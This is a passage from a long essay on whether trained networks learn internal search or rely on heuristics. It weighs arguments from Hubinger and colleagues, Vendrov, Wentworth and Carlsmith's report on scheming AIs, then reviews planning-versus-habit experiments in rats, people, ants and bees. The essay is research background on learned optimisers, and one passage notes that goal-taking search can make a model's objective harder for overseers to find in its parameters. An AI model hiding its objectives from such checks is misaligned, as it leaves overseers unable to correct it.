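Hubinger and colleagues have another argument, based on how varied a task is. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit is enough to rule out half of the remaining options. The training process can use its bits to tune heuristics, or it can use some of them to build a search procedure, which then supplies more bits whenever the network runs. The total for each situation is

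(P − f(x)) / N + x

P is the number of bits that training supplies, N is the number of situations that each need different behaviour, x is the number of bits that the network's own search supplies, and f(x) is the number of bits that training uses to build that search.

Suppose training supplies 1,000 bits, and a search that supplies 10 bits costs 600 to build.

| Different situations (N) | Bits per situation, heuristics only | Bits per situation, with search |
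|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 50 |
| 60 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10.4 |

Heuristics work better than search when a network faces few situations, because training can tune them carefully for each one. When there are many situations, search works better because it can focus on the one the network is actually in.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Its most doubtful assumption is that every situation needs completely different behaviour. A robber fly meets prey at countless distances and speeds, but one steering rule works for nearly all of them, so N is much smaller than it looks. Hubinger and colleagues also thought that many networks of the time would consist of finely tuned heuristics, since developers used far more computation to train a network than to run it.

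### A short program can be expensive to run

Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, objects that a short program can still take a lot of computation to run. His extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. Bogosort is probably the shortest sorting program, but a list of ten items has 3,628,800 possible orders, so it would need about that many shuffles on average.

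Programmers like short programs because they are easy to write and check, and the computer can usually do the extra work they require. But gradient descent has to find the best parameters for a network that can do only a fixed amount of work. Vendrov imagines a network that runs at most 50 steps in sequence, each with 100 million multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition). This gives it at most 5 billion multiply-adds to produce an answer.

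Suppose this network plays chess and needs 10 million multiply-adds to judge a position. Its 5 billion multiply-adds are then enough to judge 500 positions. If each player has about 30 legal moves, there are about 30 × 30 = 900 ways to play one move and one reply, so the network cannot examine them all. It could instead use all 5 billion to judge the current position, with 500 times as much computation. Search always has this kind of disadvantage, and Vendrov thinks gradient descent favours short programs too weakly, if at all, to make up for it.

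Heuristics can greatly reduce the computation that search needs. If they narrow each turn to 5 plausible moves, looking three moves ahead means examining 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 positions, well within the budget. A commenter on Vendrov's post expected networks to combine the two this way. Vendrov agreed that search is a matter of degree, but said he would not call a system very search-like if search did only a tiny part of the work.

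He also accepted exceptions. In randomised mazes, for example, search may be worthwhile because heuristics have few patterns to exploit. His argument does not apply to control, which does not require comparing plans.

### Does gradient descent favour short programs at all?

Vendrov thinks gradient descent favours small parameters rather than short descriptions. Developers often use weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squares of a network's parameters. A single parameter of 10 adds 100 to this sum, while a hundred parameters of 0.1 add only 1 in total. The penalty therefore favours the hundred small parameters, although they may take longer to describe.

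John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, defends the compression argument by considering how many parameter settings produce each behaviour. Suppose a network has ten parameters with ten possible values each. If a behaviour depends on the exact values of three parameters, the other seven can vary freely, so 10 million settings produce it. Only 10,000 settings produce a behaviour that depends on six. Settings picked at random would therefore produce the simpler behaviour 1,000 times as often, and Wentworth expects training to find it more often too.

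Vendrov commented on Wentworth's post that if so many parameters were free to vary, researchers should be able to shrink GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size. In practice, he said, models lost much of their ability once researchers had roughly halved them. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, answered that half was already a lot. He added that the freedom might be in combinations of parameters, in which case researchers couldn't simply delete individual ones. He also had unpublished mathematics that hinted at a link between small parameters and short descriptions. The premise that training favours short programs is therefore plausible, but nobody in this exchange established it.

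### Searching without listing every plan

Wentworth also thinks that critics of search have a crude version in mind, in which a system generates complete plans and throws out the bad ones. People rarely plan like this. Someone with a busy week who needs groceries will probably start by looking for a free hour, because free hours are scarcer than shops. They may then choose an hour at the end of the day, because frozen food has to go straight home, and pick the closest shop, without ever comparing two complete plans for the trip.

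The shopper begins by ignoring every constraint except time. Computer scientists call this problem relaxation. In a maze, ignoring the walls makes the shortest route a straight line, and the length of that line is a useful heuristic for deciding which passages to explore first. Relaxation can produce heuristics for many kinds of problem, so a network that learned it would not need a separate set for each task. Heuristics can also be useful for many goals in the same environment. For example, a busy person can start with the calendar whether they are planning a holiday or a meeting.

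Wentworth also argues that a search can use itself to solve parts of a problem. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, one can first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. This is the same kind of problem with a different destination, so storing one procedure that accepts any destination saves space. Wentworth calls such a procedure "retargetable".

Vendrov found the point about generating heuristics strong, and wrote that the post had moved him substantially towards expecting networks to search. He still rejected the compression argument. He also thought the advantage of reusing a search applied only to recurrent networks, which can run the same parameters repeatedly, and not to transformers.

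Some of their disagreement is about the word "search". Wentworth uses it for any process that can take in a wide range of goals and return a plan for each. Vendrov objected that this would include methods that calculate the answer directly. For example, adding the equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 4 gives 2x = 14, so x = 7, with no need to try other values. Hubinger and colleagues' definition excludes this calculation but includes the shopper's comparison of several free hours. *Searching for Search* adds that search algorithms seem to be much more varied than the usual examples suggest.

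### How a small genome could favour search

If compression favours search, evolution may have favoured it more than gradient descent does, because the instructions for building a brain had to fit into a genome. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck".

The human genome has 3 billion nucleotides (the letters of DNA) at 2 bits each, so it holds 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. It takes about 37 bits to pick one neuron out of 100 billion, so a list of all 100 trillion connections would need about 3.7 million billion bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. By contrast, the worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and its genome has room to specify every connection between them.

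A large brain therefore has to grow from general rules. A rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can wire a network of any size, though not a very interesting one. Zador suggests that the bottleneck favours general-purpose wiring and learning rules, and notes that the brain areas that handle vision and hearing have quite similar wiring. Gradient descent has no such limit. Training directly sets all 175 billion of GPT-3's parameters, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each.

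Hubinger and colleagues mention this difference, as does Vendrov, and it gives a reason to doubt that networks will learn to search just because humans did. But the bottleneck does not favour search alone. Zador's main claim is that most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders can hunt as soon as they are born, and young deer mice dig burrows typical of their own species even when mothers of another species raise them. So a small genome has room for many detailed heuristics as well as general learning rules.

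Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested the idea with artificial networks. They trained a small network to act as a genome for a larger one. The small network took the labels of two neurons in the larger network and output the strength of the connection between them. With about 2,000 parameters, it could generate a network of 636,010 parameters that recognised handwritten digits with 94% accuracy before any further training. A network trained in the ordinary way reached about 98%.

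The bottleneck sometimes helped networks adapt to new conditions. In one task, a simulated cheetah had to move forward as fast as it could. Networks trained without the bottleneck often made the cheetah tumble or slide on its back, which could earn as much reward as running. Networks that had been through the bottleneck made it run normally, and they adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50%. But the digit network was no better than a random one as a starting point for recognising clothes, and in a test with colour photographs the compressed networks had a head start but learned no faster.

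These results support the idea that a small genome favours simple, reusable structures. They do not show that a small genome favours search, because the networks could do all these tasks by responding directly to their inputs. In these experiments, compression seems to have produced compact heuristics.

### Is habit simpler than deliberate control?

Psychologists often distinguish habits from deliberate control, in which a person considers their current goal. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2024) explains the distinction as a result of compression. In its model, habits are simpler than deliberate control, which seems to contradict the compression argument.

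The minimum description length principle recommends the model M of some data D that makes the following sum as small as possible:

L(M) + L(D|M)

L(M) is the length of the model, and L(D|M) is the length of the corrections the model needs to reproduce the data. For example, suppose someone wants to describe 100 responses in an experiment where people usually read a word aloud but sometimes have to name the colour of its ink. The rule "always read the word" might take 10 bits, plus 7 bits for each exception. A fuller rule that includes the instructions might take 50 bits and have no exceptions. With 3 exceptions, the simple rule gives the shorter total, at 10 + 3 × 7 = 31 bits. With 10 exceptions it takes 80 bits, so the fuller rule is shorter.

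Moskovitz and colleagues built an agent from two networks. The control network chooses the actions. The default network learns to predict those choices, but the researchers penalise it for complexity. Training maximises

E[R] − λ·(L(π₀) + L(π|π₀))

E[R] is the expected reward, π₀ is the default network's behaviour and π is the control network's. The number λ determines how much simplicity matters compared with reward. The last term penalises the control network for departing from the default.

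In one test, a cue indicated which of two places the agent should go to, and one was the goal more often during training. The complete agent could reach both. When the researchers removed the control network, the agent always went to the more common place, because the default network had learned to ignore the cue. People with damage to the prefrontal cortex can make a similar mistake, heading for a familiar place instead of the one they were asked to find.

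In the study by Moskovitz and colleagues, the habit is simpler partly because it reaches only one place, while the behaviour it is compared with can reach two. Hubinger and colleagues instead compare search with a list of responses that performs equally well. The results are therefore compatible with the compression argument, but they show that a preference for simplicity can also lead to rough rules that cover only the common cases. The study is not direct evidence about search, since the control network could follow the cue without comparing plans. In another test, which psychologists use to separate planning from habit, the two networks took on distinct roles only under carefully chosen settings. Under most settings, their behaviour was a mixture.

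### Are heuristics always enough?

On some tasks, heuristics cannot reach every level of performance. A game based on a hash function is an example, and it is a reply to people who doubt that networks will ever need to search because they think heuristics can always do as well. A hash function turns any text into a string of bits that looks random, and changing a single letter in the text changes the whole string unpredictably.

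In the game, two players share ten turns. On each turn, a player adds A or B to the end of a string, and the hash of the result becomes the new string. The first player wins if the final string begins with a 1.

No known pattern connects an early choice to the final bit, so there is no useful rule of thumb, but a player who can calculate hashes can look ahead. If one player makes all ten choices, random play wins half the time. Checking both letters on the last turn raises this to three quarters, and checking all eight combinations for the last three turns raises it to about 255 games out of 256.

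If the string always starts empty, the players can face only 1,023 decisions, and a network could memorise the best choice for each. A long random starting string prevents this. But then the network has to calculate hashes, and the function in this game, SHA-256, scrambles its input in 64 sequential rounds. Vendrov's 50-step network might not be able to calculate even one hash. So the game needs search, but some networks could neither search nor find a heuristic that worked. A defender of heuristics accepted the example and said the claim was about "realistic" tasks, though he did not yet know how to define them.

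Looking for an object in a cluttered scene is a realistic task, and simple rules do very well at it. In *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules*, Zhang and Geisler (2025) showed four people 19 patches of random visual noise for a quarter of a second. Half the time, one patch contained a faint striped target. The participants had to say whether there was a target and, if so, where.

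The best possible rule gives each location k a score, assuming that the noise in different locations is unrelated:

ln pₖ + dₖ·Rₖ − dₖ²/2

Here pₖ is the probability that the target is at location k, dₖ is how visible it is there, and Rₖ is the strength of the evidence for it. The rule picks the location with the highest score, unless the score for "no target" is higher. To use it, a person would need to know how well they see in all 19 locations. In simulations, a much simpler rule that used the same d everywhere was almost as accurate, even when the true values changed at random between trials.

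For example, suppose the target is equally likely to be in either of two places, but is easier to see in the first (d = 4) than in the second (d = 2). The evidence is 1.5 for the first place and 3 for the second. If we leave out the probabilities, which are equal, the best rule gives scores of 4 × 1.5 − 8 = −2 and 2 × 3 − 2 = 4. The simpler rule, which uses d = 3 for both places, gives 0 and 4.5, so both rules pick the second place.

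The simpler rule works much less well if the visual system does not first adjust for differences in contrast. People also fall short of the best possible performance when there are several targets or when the task takes more thought, such as finding a number divisible by 13. The rule still scores every location and picks the best, although the scores are rough rather than exact. Zhang and Geisler's results therefore suggest that rough heuristics can be good enough to evaluate options, which would reduce the computation that search needs.

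### General ability and reasoning about means and ends

In the report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith argues that general ability requires something more than heuristics. People can often do a decent job of a task they have never tried, just from a description of it. Wentworth mentions someone whose job included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and getting books to other countries by Christmas. This person is very unlikely to have already had a heuristic for each of these tasks.

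Carlsmith concludes that people have a "repurposable instrumental reasoning engine", an ability to work out how to achieve almost any goal. He expects AI systems that match people on a wide range of tasks to have one too. A commenter on Wentworth's post wrote that if unfamiliar situations are common and failure is fatal, selection will favour this ability directly, whether or not it is compact.

But Carlsmith also thinks much of human behaviour comes from heuristics and impulses, like taking a cookie from a jar without having decided to. When a job stays much the same and speed matters, heuristics can work better than reasoning. A bond trader with good instincts will often do better than one who thinks through every trade, though the same instincts might fail with cryptocurrency. Carlsmith therefore expects even somewhat superhuman AI systems to rely partly on heuristics.

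His argument is convincing for a system that can handle a wide variety of new tasks, but it does not establish whether the reasoning has to happen inside a single run of the network or could happen over many runs.

### The limits of a fixed number of layers

A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, each with its own parameters, which makes some kinds of search hard to learn. A tree search applies the same operations to one position after another, but a transformer that needs an operation in both layer 10 and layer 20 has to learn it twice. It also cannot add layers when a problem is difficult.

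Researchers who make this argument expect transformers to learn a messy collection of heuristics, some of which imitate parts of a search. They expected networks not to repeat a procedure even on problems that people normally solve that way. They predicted that a general-purpose model like GPT-3 would play chess mostly by refined heuristics, and would use different circuits for chess and Go, although one search algorithm could play both. They also expected the ability to search to grow gradually, so there would be no clear moment when a model started to optimise.

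Von Oswald and colleagues found some evidence against the prediction about repeated procedures. In the small transformers they studied, the networks' own predictions improved from layer to layer, much as they would over repeated steps of an algorithm. But those networks had simple tasks that suited this solution. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that a transformer represents future moves, though it was a specialised chess network, not a general-purpose model.

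### What changes when a model reasons in writing

Current language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Each time a model adds a token, it runs again with the same parameters and can use everything it has written so far. It can therefore learn a procedure once, repeat it thousands of times, and keep intermediate results in the text.

This means the limit on layers applies to each token but not to the whole answer. It also weakens Vendrov's claim that transformers cannot benefit from reusing a search, because a model that reads its own output works much like a recurrent network. Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimisers to be more likely in systems that can save information and return to it, since this gives them more time to compute.

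By Vendrov's figures, a network that uses 5 billion multiply-adds per token would use 50 trillion to write a 10,000-token answer, in up to 500,000 successive steps. If it used 20 tokens for each chess position, it could still consider only 500 positions, but it would use 100 billion multiply-adds on each, 10,000 times as many as in the earlier example.

Written reasoning is not always search. A model doing long division may follow one procedure without considering alternatives. If it lists three ways to prove a theorem, tries them and keeps the one that works, it is searching in the full sense. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) lists "chain-of-thought", the usual name for this kind of written reasoning, among methods of search, which is accurate for the proof but not for the long division.

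A model that writes out a search can still rely mostly on heuristics. It may use them to suggest the three approaches and pick the most promising one, producing each suggestion in a single run of the network that doesn't compare alternatives. The model would then use heuristics for each token while searching over the whole answer.

The goal of such a search may come from the user's request, so a new request can give the same procedure a new goal. This is close to what Wentworth means by retargetable search. Taking goals from requests also makes it harder to check a model by looking for a learned objective in its parameters, because the parameters may contain only the ability to pursue many goals and heuristics for deciding which ones to accept.

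Language models may also learn to search from the text they train on, which contains many examples of people weighing options. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a system that learns to predict how people choose might reuse the same machinery to make its own choices.

They also expected penalties on running time to favour heuristics, because a model can respond faster if training has already worked out good responses. Developers who reward models for short answers apply this kind of penalty. A model that has solved many similar problems at length may learn to recognise the answer immediately instead of searching for it. Similarly, children learning logic puzzles start with mostly trial and error, gradually begin to see solutions at a glance, and go back to trial and error when the puzzles get harder.

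## How experiments tell planning from habit in animals and people

To tell planning from habit in animals, psychologists find a situation in which both produce the same behaviour, change one thing, and watch what the animal does before it can learn from the change. Much the same test applies to a commuter who takes the usual road to work, either from habit or after considering other routes that morning. The drive looks the same either way until a bridge closes. A driver who thinks about the road network can then work out another route before leaving, while a driver following a habit may get as far as the bridge.

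Researchers call a choice model-based if it comes from predicting the consequences of actions with a model of the task, and model-free if it comes from stored values or habits that past rewards built up. Model-based choice involves look-ahead. It is also search if the animal predicts and compares the results of several actions.

### Does a rat press a lever for food it no longer wants?

The traditional test is outcome devaluation. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a typical design. A rat learns that each of two levers delivers pellets of a different flavour. Away from the levers, the experimenter makes the rat ill after it eats one of the flavours, so that it no longer wants that flavour. The rat then returns to the levers, which now deliver no food.

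The test must withhold food, because otherwise the rat could learn that one lever had become a bad choice by tasting its pellets. To avoid that lever without tasting them, the rat has to connect two things it learned separately, that the lever leads to a particular flavour and that the flavour is now unpleasant. A model-free rat would have no reason to prefer either lever, because the value it stored for each one dates from when it liked both flavours. The second lever controls for a general loss of appetite, which might make a rat that has been ill press both levers less.

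In the classic result, rats avoid the lever for the spoiled flavour after moderate training. After much more training, under some conditions, they press both levers as before. An action that starts out goal-directed can therefore become a habit. The two kinds of behaviour also depend on different brain regions, which many researchers take as a sign of two partly separate systems.

A rat needs to make only one prediction about each lever to pass this test, so passing is better evidence of look-ahead than of elaborate planning. The test also yields little data, because a rat that keeps pressing soon learns that the levers have stopped working.

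### Two steps and an occasional surprise

Daw and colleagues designed the two-step task to get hundreds of informative choices from one person. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) explain the task in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*. The player first chooses between options A and B, which lead to one of two places that can be pictured as a red room and a blue room. A leads to the red room 70% of the time and the blue room 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. Each room offers two further options, and the chance that each one gives a reward drifts slowly between 25% and 75%.

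The most useful trials are those in which a choice leads to an unexpected room. Suppose a player chooses A, which rarely leads to the blue room, but ends up there and wins. A model-free player will tend to choose A again, because A came before a win. A model-based player will tend to switch to B, because B usually leads to the blue room, where the win occurred.

For example, suppose the player thought both rooms were worth 0.5, and the win raises the estimate for the blue room to 0.75. A model-based player now values A at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 and B at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675. A model-free player who learns at the same speed raises the value of A to 0.75 and leaves B at 0.5.

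| After choosing A | Model-free player | Model-based player |
|---|---|---|
| Red room, win | More likely to repeat A | More likely to repeat A |
| Red room, no win | Less likely to repeat A | Less likely to repeat A |
| Blue room, win | More likely to repeat A | Less likely to repeat A |
| Blue room, no win | Less likely to repeat A | More likely to repeat A |

People's choices mixed the two patterns. A win generally made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but whether they had reached the usual room also mattered.

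Planning gives almost no advantage in this task, however. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a model-based player won 55.7% of the time and a simple model-free player 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choice. If the best option in one room is rewarded 60% of the time and the best in the other 40%, a player who always picks the right first option wins 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54% of the time, and one who always picks the wrong one wins 46%. Kool and colleagues found no benefit from planning at any of the learning speeds or levels of randomness they simulated. They then designed a version in which planning won more rewards, and people planned more. So someone who shows little planning in the original task may be able to plan but see no benefit in doing so.

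### When a habit passes for planning

Animals are even less likely than people to use a difficult strategy that earns nothing extra, so Akam and colleagues simulated a version of the task in which planning earned more. The first choice led to its usual room 80% of the time. Each room had one option, which gave a reward 80% of the time in one room and 20% in the other, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. The model-based player now won 64.9% of the time and the simple model-free player 59.4%.

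But this version made the simple model-free player look as if it was planning. The player ignored which room it had reached, yet it was more likely to repeat a choice after a win in the usual room than after a win in the unusual one. Researchers normally take a difference like this as a sign of planning. However, a player that picks the better first option usually already clearly preferred it, so it will probably repeat that choice whatever happens. Picking the better option also leads to a win in the usual room 64% of the time, compared with 16% for the worse option. Wins in the usual room therefore come disproportionately from trials on which the player was likely to repeat its choice anyway. The false sign of planning disappeared when the researchers controlled for whether each choice had been the better one.

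That correction does not help with another strategy, which treats the last result as a cue. It has four rules:

- After a win in the red room, choose A.
- After a loss in the red room, choose B.
- After a win in the blue room, choose B.
- After a loss in the blue room, choose A.

An animal could learn these rules by trial and error, as it might learn to press a lever when a light comes on. If the red room is the good one, a visit there ends in a win 80% of the time and a visit to the blue room ends in a loss 80% of the time, and both outcomes lead to choosing A next. The rules therefore pick the better option on about 80% of trials and win about 60% of the time, slightly more than the simple model-free player. They also reproduce every row of the model-based column. An experimenter can still distinguish them from model-based play because only the most recent trial affects the next choice,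 whereas a model-based player's choices reflect several earlier trials.

A more sophisticated strategy removes even this clue. It keeps a running estimate of which room is the good one and follows a fixed rule of choosing A if that room is red and B if it is blue. It never predicts where an action will lead. In the simulations it won about as often as the model-based player, and its choices depended on earlier trials in much the same way. Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by checking which strategy fitted the choices better, but they had 100,000 simulated trials for each, whereas a person in the original task usually completes about 200.

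They did not conclude that the earlier studies of people were wrong. The participants had been told how the task worked and had little time to develop such habits. The problem is more serious for laboratory animals, which may practise for thousands of trials. Researchers can limit the practice or record brain activity. They can also occasionally reverse which option leads to which room, so that "after a win in the red room, choose A" stops working, while a model-based player only has to update its knowledge of where A leads.

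### Can an ant take a shortcut without a map?

The third test is whether an animal can take a novel shortcut. If it has travelled from its nest to each of two feeding sites but never between them, a direct trip from one site to the other suggests that it knows how the sites are arranged. The psychologist Edward Tolman called this kind of knowledge a "cognitive map" in 1948.

A simpler explanation for shortcuts may be path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up each stretch of a journey. An ant that walks 30 m east and then 40 m north is 50 m from its nest, and can go straight back without recognising anything on the way. Németh, Stojić and Nadasdy (2025), in *Navigating space and the developing mind*, note that researchers often mistake such shortcuts for evidence of a mental map.

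Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, tested how much the simpler explanation could account for. They built an artificial neural network based on findings about desert ants. One part does path integration and can store the position of a feeding site relative to the nest. Other parts each pair a landmark with a walking direction. "Motivation" units switch these memories on and off, so that a landmark memory used on the trip home has no effect on the trip out. If two landmark memories are active at once, they inhibit each other until one suppresses the other. No memory can use information stored in another, and the network does not store the order of the landmarks on a route.

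Even so, the simulated ant takes shortcuts. Suppose site A is 30 m east of the nest, site B is 30 m north, and the ant has stored the positions of both. It walks to A and finds no food, so its motivation switches to B. The path integrator subtracts the ant's present position from the stored position of B. In metres east and north, this is (0, 30) − (30, 0) = (−30, 30), so the ant heads north-west and reaches B by a route it has never taken. It does not need its memory of A for this, because the path integrator tracked its position as it walked there.

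Here, distributed heuristics produce behaviour that seems to need a central plan. As with the flies that intercept prey by a steering rule, showing that a simple system can produce a behaviour does not prove that the animal produces it that way. Cruse and Wehner argue that if the simpler account works, we need not assume a map.

### Radar-tracked honeybees

Most of the evidence for a map comes from honeybees. In *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* (2023), Menzel, a leading defender of the idea, reviews his experiments with bees that carried small radar transponders. In a typical experiment, the researchers trained bees to fly between the hive and a feeder, caught them as they were about to fly home, and released them elsewhere in the area. The bees first flew in the direction that would have taken them home from the feeder. When they did not find the hive, they circled for a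 while and then flew straight. About two thirds went directly to the hive, and a third went by way of the feeder.

Cruse and Wehner's network can reproduce the behaviour of the first group. A simulated bee searches until it comes across a landmark that it has paired with a direction home. The second group is harder to explain, and the researchers had to assume that the motivations to go out and to go home were both active and alternated.

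Menzel replies that the straight flights began in many different places, so no particular landmark seems to have set them off. He adds that the horizon was almost flat, so the bees are unlikely to have steered by matching its outline to a remembered view.

In another experiment, the researchers anaesthetised some bees for six hours, which slowed or stopped their internal clocks. Bees use the sun as a compass and need a sense of time to allow for its movement across the sky. As expected, the treated bees first flew in the wrong direction when released, but they then found the hive as well and as quickly as untreated bees. This counts against the simplest version of the network, in which each landmark memory gives a compass direction, because the bees' compass was wrong. A memory such as "fly along the track towards the trees" would still work. Critics suggested that the bees might have seen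 small features of the horizon or reset their clocks within minutes. Menzel answers that bees' eyes are not sharp enough to see such features and that resetting the clock takes days.

Cruse and Wehner proposed a more decisive experiment, in which researchers would catch an ant as it leaves the nest, carry it to site A and let it find that there is no food. Its path integrator would still be at zero, as if it had not left home, so with the layout described above, Cruse and Wehner's network would send it 30 m north from A, to a spot 30 m east of B. An animal that recognised A and knew where both sites were would go straight to B.

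One of the studies in Menzel's review comes close to this. Honeybees use a "waggle dance" to tell one another the direction and distance of food from the hive. The researchers caught bees that had followed a dance and released them at other places. The bees first flew roughly the direction and distance indicated by the dance, which led them to the wrong place because they had not started from the hive. But their later searching also tended towards the real location of the food. They could not have worked out where that was by path integration, since they had not flown to the release site. The result suggests that bees can relate different places to one another, although a tendency in their search flights is weaker evidence than a straight flight to the food would be.

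### Separate memories that could work together

*Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* (Patel, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) suggests a compromise. The team clipped bumblebees' wings to make them walk, and put them in a round arena 1.5 m across, with a feeder in the middle and no useful landmarks. The only clue to direction was polarised light from above. After three days of training, the researchers rotated the light pattern by 90°. A bee that kept track of its walk to the feeder would now set off towards the hive, while one that relied on its memory of the previous days would set off at right angles to that direction.

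Six bees mostly followed the old memory on their first attempts to get home, but gradually changed to the correct direction over ten trips. They could have learned to ignore the old memory and trust path integration, or they could have stored a new memory. To find out which, the researchers waited until each of another 13 bees had succeeded twice in a row, then carried it straight to the feeder. These bees had no outward walk to keep track of but still mostly headed along the correct line, so they must have stored the new direction. They also sometimes searched where the old memory would have led them, which means they had at least two long-term memories of the way home.

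Patel and colleagues propose that bees could combine such memories into a "vector map". If a bee at A remembers that home is (−30, 0) from A and (0, −30) from B, subtracting the second vector from the first gives (−30, 30), the direct route from A to B. The researchers did not test whether bees do this calculation, but models suggest that a few hundred neurons would be enough.

An animal with a vector map would pass Cruse and Wehner's test, although it has no single picture of its surroundings. Cruse and Wehner would even say it has a cognitive map, since their definition requires only that an animal can use a memory outside the context where the memory formed. Menzel agrees that many stored directions, each tied to a known place, would formally be enough for a map. The dispute is therefore partly about what "cognitive map" means and partly about whether insects can combine memories in new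 ways. The evidence from honeybees on the second question is suggestive but indirect.

### Seven bees, five flowers and 120 routes

Bumblebees also find short routes between several flowers. Lihoreau, Raine and colleagues (2012), in *Radar Tracking and Motion-Sensitive Cameras on Flowers*, placed five artificial flowers in a pentagon with sides of 50 m. Each held a fifth of the nectar a bee could carry, so a bee had to visit all five for a full load. It could visit them in 120 possible orders, and the shortest route was 312 m long. One inexperienced bee flew 1,953 m on its first trip. Experienced bees flew 458 m on average, and all seven bees settled on one of the two best orders, clockwise or anticlockwise.

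The full record of flights suggests that the bees did something simpler than compare routes in their heads, although the final flights alone could give that impression. The bees first flew the best order after about 18 trips, having tried only some of the possible orders. Always flying to the nearest unvisited flower would not explain their behaviour, since they broke this rule on about half of the trips on which they visited all five flowers. They also did not visit the flowers in the order they had found them.

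The researchers wrote a heuristic that matched the bees' behaviour well. A simulated bee begins with a preference for short flights between neighbouring flowers. Whenever it completes a route shorter than any it has flown before, it becomes more likely to repeat each flight in that route. These flights gradually become habits, and the bee stops making the others.

Under this heuristic, the bee compares routes only after flying them, so it improves by trial and error, as a rat does when it learns which lever gives a reward. The match is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers based the heuristic on the movements of the same bees. In a better test, they removed one flower and put another elsewhere. The three bees they tracked kept returning to the empty spot in the usual order, often flying the whole circuit twice to collect enough nectar. Only one found the new flower in eight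 trips. Repeating the old circuit fits a learned routine better than a map, though a bee with a map would also have had to search for a flower it had never seen.

### The wasp that became a byword for mindlessness

The best-known story about insect routines is about the digger wasp *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a short distance while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the usual version, she repeats this for as long as the experimenter keeps moving the cricket.

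Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the Sphex story famous in cognitive science, as Keijzer (2013) recounts in *The Sphex story*. The word "sphexishness", used in the title of *Sphexishness and Capability*, comes from the story and means being stuck in a routine without noticing. Keijzer calls the story "questionable". He traces the observation to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre in 1879, found no experiment on it later than 1985, and argues that the results do not match the story's simple message. Fabre himself described wasps from another group that gave up the routine after two or three repetitions and pulled the cricket straight in.

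Even if every wasp repeated the check, this would not prove much about whether the routine is rigid, because a wasp that finds her cricket has moved may have good reason to inspect the burrow again before putting food in it. Repetition shows that a routine is rigid only if the animal could have known that repeating it was pointless. The rat experiment therefore first establishes that the animal dislikes the food.

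### How far ahead do people plan?

Researchers can give people tasks that demand much more planning. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes puzzles in which players trace a path through a grid to collect "gems" without crossing the same point twice. In some puzzles, always moving to the nearest gem works. In others, this leads to a dead end, and the player has to think up to eight gems ahead. Solving one of the harder puzzles shows that the player didn't always move to the nearest gem, but it doesn't show how they chose their moves instead.

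Van Opheusden and colleagues measured planning in more detail in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), using a version of four-in-a-row on a four-by-nine board with about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions. Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues explain the method in *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025). A computer model scores positions by simple features, such as two or three pieces in a row and closeness to the centre. It explores the most promising moves first, discards those that score much worse than the best, and stops after a while. It sometimes omits a feature. The researchers adjust the model until it plays as much like a particular person as possible, then measure how many moves ahead it searches.

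The depth is therefore inferred from the person's moves, and the estimate depends on the model being roughly right. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* describes one way to check the model, which used neural networks trained on a very large number of human games to estimate how well any model could predict the moves. A planning model that falls short of this limit is missing something about how people play.

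Holton and colleagues used the game to compare ten patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, with eight patients with damage elsewhere and 30 healthy people. The patients with ventromedial damage played worse than both other groups. They were more likely to overlook features of the board, such as a chance to win or a need to block. They also looked less far ahead than the other patients, but the difference from healthy people was not statistically significant. They were not significantly worse at weighing up the features they did notice. The groups were small, but the results suggest that planning has separate parts, and that a person can lose some of them while their heuristics remain mostly intact.

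The same paper shows how much the results can depend on the test. In a version of the two-step task, neither the patients nor the healthy participants showed significant signs of model-based choice, and the groups did not differ. Yet both groups responded more slowly after a choice led to the unusual place. They had noticed where each option usually led, but did not seem to use this when choosing. The participants were mostly in their fifties and sixties, and other studies have found less model-based choice in older people. They may also not have thought planning was worth the effort.

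### Does practice replace search or deepen it?

Experiments on overtrained rats seem to show that practice replaces planning with habit. An influential account of chess skill suggests the same. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* explains that, on this account, strong players store many typical arrangements of pieces in memory, linked to typical moves. When they recognise an arrangement, a good move comes to mind, which is how a grandmaster can play well with only a second to think.

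Van Opheusden and colleagues found that four-in-a-row players looked further ahead and overlooked fewer features as they gained experience. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* puts the search depth of players with hours of practice at about five moves. For people new to a game, it proposes a model with a shallower search and a simpler way of judging positions.

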